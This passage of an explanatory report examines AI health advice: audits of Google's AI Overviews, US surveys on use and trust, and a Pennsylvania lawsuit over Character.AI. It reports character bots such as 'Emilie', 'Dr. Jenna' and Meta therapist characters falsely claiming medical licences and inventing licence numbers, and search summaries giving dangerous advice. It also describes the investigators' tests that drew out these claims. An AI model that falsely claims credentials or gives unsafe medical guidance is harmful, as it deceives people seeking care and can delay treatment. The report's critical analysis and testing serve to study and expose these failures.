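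The researchers also found 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of the results pages. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so Google was apparently filtering out some of its worst answers. Using "safe" or "unsafe" in a question had no clear effect on whether the overview was positive or negative, so the audit does not support the worry that overviews confirm what users already suspect.

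These findings cover one subject, in English, over two days in 2025. In a smaller, informal test described in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, Mendès France (2026) searched for books about Lyme disease after Google's AI overviews reached France in July 2026. All 24 overviews recommended a book by a doctor who defends a theory of "chronic Lyme" that 24 learned societies reject, and none included a warning. One overview called the book "a major work". The book exists, so a check for invented references would not have caught the problem.

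### The Guardian's investigations and Google's reply

Journalists have looked for harmful errors more directly. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that a Google AI overview had wrongly told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the opposite, and specialists warned that following this advice might make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

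According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google replied that the vast majority of its AI Overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. On January 12, Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reported that Google had removed some of the summaries, including one with wrong information about liver function tests.

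This kind of investigation can prove that dangerous errors occur, but not how often, because the journalists looked for bad answers and did not report how many good ones they passed over. Google could calculate an error rate from its own records, but "the vast majority" could mean 99% or 90%. Either would leave many people with wrong answers, given the size of Google's audience.

The comparison with featured snippets offers limited reassurance. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, the overview and the snippet gave opposite answers or numbers that did not overlap in about 20% of pairs. If at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, and overviews and snippets were equally accurate, each would have been wrong in at least 10% of the cases where both appeared. The figure could be lower, because some of the conflicting numbers may both have been defensible.

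The cancer charity the Eve Appeal found that Google's summary changed when it repeated the same search, drawing on different sources each time. Disputes over screenshots are therefore hard to settle, since Google and a journalist may both accurately describe what they saw. Menczer argues that independent researchers also can't measure the harm from errors in these summaries.

The Guardian's February investigation covered the disclaimer that users saw only after clicking "Show more". The article quotes Google as saying that overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". The audit of pregnancy and baby care suggests that they rarely did so in 2025. Google's statement could still be accurate if most of the audit's questions did not need an expert, but neither the audit nor the investigation determined whether they did.

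### How the two products compare

| | General-purpose assistants | Google's AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | From none in 11 answers (ChatGPT 5.5, wrist injury) to about half (older models, misleading questions) | Dangerous examples, but no error rate; 32% conflicted with the snippet when both appeared |
| Referral to a professional | 95% of mental health answers to patients and caregivers | 11% of answers on pregnancy and baby care |
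| Disclaimer | About 1% of answers from 2025 models; 14% of the mental health answers to patients and caregivers; usually a fixed notice on the screen too | Only after "Show more" in the February 2026 investigation |
| Signs of backing | Phrases such as "FDA approved" and "gold standard"; references sometimes invented | Links beside the text, nearly half of them to sources of low or medium credibility |

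Part of the large difference in referrals comes from the questions. Flathers and colleagues described people with symptoms who were asking for help, while many of the searches in Hu's audit were requests for general information. An assistant given one of those short searches might not recommend a doctor either. The audits also differed in year, subject and definitions, so the table can't show which product is more accurate.

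In a fair comparison, testers would ask both products the same questions, several times each, through the interfaces people use. The questions would include short ones such as "my chest feels tight after I eat, what is it?" as well as full descriptions. Scorers would record dangerous omissions separately from harmless extra suggestions and check whether each referral was urgent enough. An answer to the man's question that recommended seeing a doctor at some point would pass most of the audits described here, even if it never mentioned that tightness on the stairs needs prompt attention.

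## Surveys: who asks AI about health, and whom they say they believe

In early 2026, 32% of US adults said they had used general-purpose AI tools for health information or advice in the past year, according to a poll of 1,343 people by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. More had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%).

The most common use was looking up symptoms or general information about a condition, which 27% of adults had done for their physical health. About 16% had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among people who used AI for health, 41% had uploaded medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, which could supply details that Bean's participants left out of their messages.

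### How the wording changes the number

A second poll by KFF (2026), in May, found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. The table of questions and answers shows that only 41% chose "never", so about 59% did so at least occasionally. That is nearly double the first poll's figure, but use can't have grown that much in the ten weeks between the polls. Someone who has tried AI for health once or twice, perhaps more than a year ago, could easily answer "occasionally".

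Two Pew Research Center surveys differ in a similar way. In October 2025, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues asked 5,111 adults how often they got health information from chatbots (*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 2026). In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam first asked 3,488 adults whether they ever used a chatbot, then put the health questions only to the 51% who did (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). The later survey found fewer people using chatbots for health overall, although use was probably growing. Raynes and Maese report a lower figure than either from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults (*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

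| Survey | What people said they did | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Use it at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Use it at least occasionally | 59% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
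| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025 | Get it at least rarely | 40% |
| Raynes and Maese, October–December 2025 | Have used AI for health | 25% |

The surveys suggest that about three in ten US adults deliberately ask AI about health with some regularity, and that many more have tried it. The rise from 17% to 29% is the best evidence of growth, because KFF asked the same question both times.

There is less data on search summaries. In April 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 79% of adults were likely to look online for an answer to a health question. Of these, 65% had seen AI-generated responses at the top of the results, or about half of all adults.

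OpenAI's figures are much larger because they cover the whole world. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users sends one every week, and more than 40 million people do every day. Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but the company decides what counts as healthcare, which may include questions about insurance and bills. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) reports a separate OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for health. That is close to KFF's "at least occasionally" figure but about twice most of the others.

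### Whom people say they believe

People rate doctors highest in every comparison. Pasquini's team asked people to rate the sources they used, and 65% called information from health care providers extremely or very accurate. The figure was 48% for major health websites such as WebMD, 18% for chatbots and 7% for social media. In the Annenberg survey, 90% had confidence in their own primary care provider.

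None of these surveys used the same wording for clinicians, search engines, AI summaries and chatbots, so we can't fully rank them. Even for AI alone, the answers depend heavily on the question.

| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | People who ever get health information from chatbots | Accuracy | 18% extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat |
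| KFF, February–March 2026 | People who used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust in it to give reliable health information | 69% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| Raynes and Maese | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Trust in its accuracy | 33% trust, 33% neither, 34% distrust |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | People who look for health information online | Reliability of AI-generated health information | 8% very reliable, 55% somewhat |
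| Kikuchi and colleagues | People who use chatbots for health | Helpfulness | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat |

A journalist could truthfully report from the first row that either 18% or 76% of users think chatbots are accurate. The gap between KFF and Gallup may come largely from Gallup's middle option, which a third of its respondents chose. If they had all chosen "trust", Gallup's total for trust would have been 66%, close to KFF's.

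KFF also asked in May how confident people were that they could tell true health information from false. For information from a doctor, 80% were confident, compared with 61% for social media and 56% for AI. Someone who thinks most health posts are nonsense may feel very confident about spotting it, so these figures don't show that people trust social media more than AI. Confidence about AI was higher among those who used it for health at least monthly (69%) than among everyone else (51%). But readers in Shekar's experiment rated inaccurate AI answers almost as trustworthy as accurate ones, so regular users may be more comfortable with AI without being any better at catching its mistakes.

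People also say they value credentials. In Pasquini's survey, 75% said it was extremely or very important that the people they get health information from have medical training, and 23% said the same about being likable. The health workers in Rajasthan might have answered similarly, but they followed nearly all of the friendly bot's wrong advice.

### Language models and search engines compared

*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 2,002 Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. When asked which tools they used for health questions, 96% said search engines and 32% said language models. A follow-up survey asked 281 people who used both to rate each one.

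These respondents trusted language models and search engines about equally. They found language models less useful, but less biased, less favourable to advertisers and less likely to provoke negative feelings. When asked where they went first with a health question, 62% named a search engine, 14% a language model and 7% a doctor's appointment.

Mendel suggests that two parts of trust cancelled out. Search engines seemed more competent, but language models seemed less likely to favor advertisers over users. Most participants also found language models more human-like than search engines. These findings don't fit well with Sundar's idea that software seems less objective the more human it seems, though the advertising on search pages may explain the mismatch.

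All 281 participants had chosen to use language models for health, so the survey left out people who distrusted the models too much to try them. It also came before Google's general launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, whereas a person who rates "Google" today may be rating an AI summary.

An earlier laboratory study, *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer preference. Its 21 participants looked up answers to health questions with both Google and ChatGPT, rated their trust after each task, and trusted ChatGPT more. They were rating answers they had just read, whereas Mendel's participants gave general impressions, and a fluent answer may be more persuasive on the screen than in memory. But 21 people recruited on a campus are too few to settle the question.

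### Who is most exposed

The surveys clearly support the idea that young people rely on AI for health more than others do. They partly support the same idea about people without a regular doctor. People who distrust medicine and people with low health literacy also seem likely to rely on AI more, but the surveys contain hardly any evidence that they do.

In Pasquini's survey, 32% of adults under 30 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. But KFF's May poll found that people aged 30 to 49 were also frequent users, and in the Annenberg survey those aged 35 to 49 were the most likely to have seen AI summaries. KFF also found that 21% of all adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice and then not seen a doctor about it, about twice the share among older adults, though some of them presumably didn't need to see one.

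The best evidence on people without a regular doctor comes from comparing people with and without insurance. Uninsured people were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after Pasquini's team accounted for age, income and other factors. KFF found no such difference for physical health, but a large one for mental health (30% of uninsured adults, compared with 14% of insured adults). Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* combines physical and mental health, and gives KFF's figures as 40% for uninsured adults and 31% for insured adults.

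People's stated reasons also suggest that some turn to AI because they have trouble getting care. Among AI health users under 30, 38% told KFF that a major reason they used AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. However, none of these surveys directly compared people who have a regular doctor with people who don't.

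The evidence on distrust is weaker. Gallup found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. This explains why some people use AI, but it doesn't show that distrustful people use it more, because Gallup didn't report how many non-users had felt the same. In Landrum's experiment, people with more medical scepticism rated the "AI nurse" more highly, which makes it plausible that distrustful people use AI more, but the experiment didn't measure use.

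None of the surveys measured health literacy, for which education is a rough substitute. Kikuchi and colleagues found that graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health, while KFF found little difference by education or income. Even if people with low health literacy don't use chatbots more, they could be at greater risk from each answer they read, though surveys of use can't show whether they are.

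### No figures for character bots

These surveys don't estimate how many people ask character bots about health. The Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples of chatbots, and KFF's lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who talks to "Dr Ellen" might answer yes, or might not think the question covers her.

The closest figure is from KFF, which found that 9% of adults had used AI in the past year to talk through mental health concerns as if with a companion, though they may have used ChatGPT rather than a character bot. Pew also asked for opinions about other people using chatbots for loneliness, and 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help, while 19% said the opposite. The number of uses in the formula for expected harm is therefore unknown for character bots. A pollster could start to fill this gap by asking whether people had ever discussed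 a symptom with a chatbot that played a doctor, nurse or therapist.

### Why people use a source they say they don't trust

Among the recent users of AI for health in Gallup's survey, as many distrusted the information as trusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Still, 14% said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), published by Gallup's survey partner West Health, puts the number who have ever used AI for health at over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

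Survey averages can hide a large gap in trust between users and non-users. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Since users were 29% of adults, the average for the whole public would be about 33%, which is far from the figure for either group. The poll can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use.

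The rest of the explanation is that using a source to get started takes less trust than obeying it. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had researched a problem with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards. Someone who already has an appointment can read a doubtful answer with less risk, because the doctor can correct it. In KFF's survey, 65% of users gave speed as a major reason for using AI. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. She has to consider the morning of work she would miss, as well as how the answer compares with a doctor's opinion.

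This reasoning is sound for minor ailments, but the user has to know which ailments are minor, and the man with the tight chest can't be sure his is.

### What surveys miss

Many people read AI summaries without meaning to ask an AI anything, and may not remember it. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of people who look up health questions online did not report having seen an AI response. But Google returned one for 51% of health queries in Li and Aral's test several months earlier. At that rate, if each search were independent, someone who made five health searches would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Some of the 35% probably search rarely or use another search engine, but others must have read a summary without realizing what it was. Surveys limited to "chatbots" will miss even more of this exposure.

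People's reports of how often they check AI answers are also unreliable. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said they always or often followed links to other sources after seeing an AI response, but in the experiments that recorded clicks, most participants never opened a link. The settings differ, and people may check more when their own health is at stake, but the gap is wide enough to make the 65% doubtful. In KFF's survey, 58% of those who used AI for physical health advice said they later saw a doctor, but this doesn't show whether the advice sped up the visit, delayed it or had no effect.

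A single question about trust also can't show how trust differs between tasks. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants preferred AI to ordinary search only for companionship, and favoured it least for medical questions. Sun's participants trusted answers about symptoms, treatments and general facts to a similar degree, so the larger difference may be between seeking facts and seeking company. People may also trust AI's general qualities more than its advice in practice. Zhou's participants rated its competence, honesty and goodwill higher than statements about relying on it or acting on what it told them.

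## Character bots that claim to be doctors, and reported cases of harm

No survey has counted the people who describe their symptoms to character bots. A lawsuit in Pennsylvania records what one bot told a state investigator who described symptoms to it while testing the site. Because this was a test, the case is evidence of what the product will claim but only weak evidence of what patients believe.

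### An investigator searches for "psychiatry"

Pennsylvania's Department of State, whose boards license the state's doctors, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. According to the department's complaint, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg and searched the site for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

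He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

Emilie also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years, and been fully registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the licence number PS306189. According to the state, that number is not a valid medical licence.

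Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026. The complaint doesn't define an interaction. If it means a single message, and a typical chat has 50 messages, the total is only about 900 chats. The count also doesn't show how many users had real symptoms or how many asked about a licence. But Emilie was one of many characters that came up in the search, and users have created more than 18 million characters on the site.

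### What the state has to prove

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids treating patients without a licence. It also forbids purporting to practise medicine, or presenting oneself as authorised to practise, whether through a title such as "physician" or in some other way. The state argues that both the title of psychiatrist and the false licence number broke this rule, and that the company is responsible because it let the character talk to the public. The state wants a court order to stop the conduct and does not ask for damages.

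Under this theory, the state doesn't need to prove that Emilie gave bad advice. Under the Act, it also doesn't need to show that anyone was injured. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), the court has to decide whether an AI character can go beyond roleplay and engage in conduct that the state regulates as medicine.

The state may find it harder to show that the company itself presented Emilie as a doctor. The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as a user-created character, so a user probably supplied the title. The Pennsylvania licence number is better evidence against the company than the title, because the company's model wrote the replies and a user seems unlikely to have supplied the number in advance.

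An earlier case shows how unsettled the law is. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) describes a Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app is a product for claims about defects in it, rather than about ideas or expressions within it, and she was not yet prepared to treat the characters' output as protected speech. A character's false claim to a licence is an expression, but the lack of any safeguard to block it looks more like a defect. The family settled, so the court never resolved these questions.

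No ruling on Pennsylvania's request is publicly known as of early December 2026. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing health and safety rules, so Pennsylvania's case could probably continue.

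Two days after the filing, Pennsylvania and many other states told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address chatbots that pose as doctors, among other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million and plans to keep it running. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. If it approves the sale, a ruling against Character Technologies may come after the new owner has taken over the characters.

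The state's evidence so far is the investigator's signed account, verified under penalty of law, and the state's own licence records. Together, they are good evidence that Emilie claimed to be licensed and gave a false licence number. Whether that was unlawful practice of medicine is undecided. The complaint does not allege that any patient believed Emilie or came to harm.

### A notice that says fiction, and a character that says it is licensed

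Character.AI's defence relies on its disclaimers. In a statement quoted by KDNK (2026), the company said that every chat prominently reminds users that a character "is not a real person" and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. It also said that it warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Dechert summarises the resulting legal argument that someone who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument would be stronger against an injured patient's claim for damages than against Pennsylvania's suit, which doesn't depend on anyone's reliance.

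The company is surely right about some users. For someone who came to role-play, the notice and the licence number don't conflict, because a fictional psychiatrist can have a fictional licence. Emilie's description even casts the user as the patient.

A user who isn't sure what Emilie is will read the same screen differently. The notice is general and stays the same whatever the user types. But Emilie, after discussing the user's depression, answers a direct question with a specific licence number. The user might reasonably conclude that the notice applies to the site's pirate and film-star characters but not to Emilie.

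Asking whether a doctor is licensed locally is one of the few sensible checks a layperson can make. It usually works with people because a real doctor can answer truthfully and an impostor risks prosecution. Emilie's answer was falsely reassuring, so a careful user who asked could have come away more deceived than one who never did.

A licence number is normally an expensive cue in Liao and Sundar's sense, but a language model can easily make one up. Users could look the number up in the state's records, but that takes more effort than opening a citation link, and most people in the citation experiments never did even that.

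In experiments, a standing notice had little effect on trust in ordinary chatbots. None of the experiments included a character that contradicts the notice, so any estimate of its effect here is a guess. The company could reduce the conflict by having the character drop its role whenever a user asks about credentials. That would interrupt the fiction only for users who seem to doubt it.

### Other characters with licence numbers

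Other chatbots have also claimed, like Emilie, to be licensed doctors. For *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026), Jaxon White of the news outlet Spotlight PA repeated the state's test on ten other popular companion and role-play products. The test involved choosing or creating a doctor character, giving it a hypothetical list of symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances, so a language model asked to play a doctor does not have to claim a licence.

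Some of the five results are more worrying than others. Replika and Nomi require users to create their own characters. The Replika character first said that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter had told the character that it was a doctor. A user who has typed that instruction knows why the character claims to be one. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was already on the site, with more than 37,000 "connectors" by the site's count, so a new user wouldn't have that reason to doubt the claim. Dr. Jenna suggested that the reporter's symptoms could come from depression.

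404 Media, a technology news site, found the same behaviour among therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio, where users build chatbots. Its reporter talked for weeks to characters made by other people and some she had made herself. When she pressed them for credentials, most listed licence numbers and degrees. One claimed a doctorate, a board certification and more than ten years of experience, and offered to guide her through checking its licence number on an official website. Like a citation, this offer is a cue that makes the claim look checkable, and it works best on people who don't check. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US regulators to investigate therapist characters on Meta's platform and Character.AI.

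These tests show that several companies had not blocked an obvious lie, a character's claim to hold a medical licence. Blocking it should be fairly easy, because a company can anticipate the question and the true answer is always no. The testers in all these cases asked leading questions, so their results don't show how often a doctor character claims a licence unprompted in an ordinary chat.

### Laws on implied credentials

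States have taken two approaches to such characters. One is to regulate the claim to be a doctor. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, makes the state's existing rules on protected medical titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. It also bans wording in the system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation. A character like Emilie would seem to break this rule whenever it claimed a licence, unless a court accepted the notice as a defence.

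A New York bill, S7263A, would rule out that defence. Dechert reports that it passed the state's Senate on May 26, 2026, and then went to the Assembly. An operator could not "waive or disclaim liability" by telling users they are talking to a chatbot. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let individuals sue.

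The second approach is to restrict the service. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having such bans by November 2026. The bans concern mental health, so they may apply to Emilie but would not apply to "Dr Ellen, heart specialist". To cover Ellen, a state would need a rule about titles or licences like those in California and Pennsylvania.

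The friend bot in Rajasthan suggests that rules about titles address only part of the problem. A character could comply fully with AB 489 while introducing itself as a fellow heart patient and persuading users with a story about its own reflux. Still, a false claim to a licence doesn't help a user with a real symptom, so banning such claims would do little harm even if the benefit is small.

### People who acted on the advice

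Nobody in the tests of doctor characters was ill, so evidence on whether AI advice has injured anyone has to come from case reports and lawsuits. The best-known ones concern ChatGPT. Blaming the advice for an injury requires evidence showing what the assistant wrote, that the person acted because of it, and that the action caused the harm.

The clearest published case is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he went to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He became paranoid and had hallucinations,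 but improved with treatment during a three-week stay.

Bromide almost certainly made the man ill. The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is weaker, because it comes from his own account and his doctors never saw the conversation. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer the man received may have been correct for a question he didn't mean to ask. If so, this was a communication failure like those in Bean's trial, but with a much worse result.

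The cues in this case were modest. ChatGPT had a familiar name and, presumably, its usual fluent manner, but it had no medical title, so a ban on false credentials would not have protected the man. As far as the doctors could tell, it had not presented bromide as a treatment either. The man had studied nutrition at college, which may have made him more confident about experimenting on himself.

In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), Saenger and colleagues describe a patient who used ChatGPT to evaluate his symptoms and delayed getting help because its answer was wrong. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Its symptoms pass, but they can warn of a full stroke, so the delay put him in danger. The title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, but people may also wait when symptoms fade, even if they have consulted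 nobody, so it's hard to say how much sooner he would have sought help otherwise. As in the bromide case, the advice came from a general-purpose assistant that didn't claim to have a medical licence.

The third case is so far only an allegation. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice. He says he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. For a pastor, spiritual guidance may have been a stronger cue than a white coat, because it suggests that the adviser shares his values. It is a cue of goodwill rather than expertise, so no rule about medical titles would cover it.

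If he saved the chats, the court can read what ChatGPT told him, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do. The court would still have to decide when he would otherwise have seen a doctor, and whether treatment then would have prevented the embolism. Moen found that, as of October 25, 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Several lawsuits over deaths and injuries involve character bots, but they mostly concern harm other than from medical advice. Moen summarises the states' description of the private suits, in which families alleged that chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content and violence. Moen quotes no finding against the company in any of the lawsuits. Four of the families settled, and their cases ended in October 2026. The lawsuits are a serious reason for concern about the product, but they are not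 evidence that people follow a character's advice about a drug or a symptom. No well-documented case of that seems to have been published.

The same is true of search summaries. The Guardian did not identify a patient who had followed the dangerous advice it found in AI Overviews.

### From a few cases to a rate

One good case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible. In the bromide case, a person acted on an assistant's answer, bought a chemical, ate it for three months and ended up in hospital. No experiment could ethically have shown this. But cases can't show how often such harm happens, because nobody knows what share of them is published. Three published cases could represent 30 injuries if one in ten is published, or 300,000 if one in 100,000 is.

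Published cases are also a biased sample. The patient has to mention the AI, the doctor has to think it matters, and a journal's editors have to find the case interesting. Bromide poisoning meets these conditions because it is now so rare that doctors look for an explanation. A heart attack after a day's delay is common, so if the man with the tight chest takes an antacid on an assistant's advice and collapses the next morning, his records may show only that he came in late. The most frequent harms from AI advice could therefore be the least likely to appear in a journal.

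Court cases also leave out people whom AI helped, because a user who is told "this could be your heart" and gets to hospital in time has no reason to sue.

How much evidence survives depends on the product. Assistants and character sites usually keep a user's chats, so a patient can show them to a doctor or a lawyer. Character.AI says that its adult users' chat histories will move to the new owner when the platform is sold. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general who oppose the auction say users had confided in characters posing as "therapist" and "physician". Those chats might contain cases that no journal has published, but researchers could not read them without raising the privacy concerns that led the states to object.

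An AI Overview usually leaves much less of a record. The browser's history may list the search but not the summary that appeared above the results. Because summaries can change from one search to the next, a doctor can't reliably recreate what the patient read. If emergency room staff asked the man why he waited, he would probably say that he had looked it up on Google, and nobody would think to note that AI was involved.
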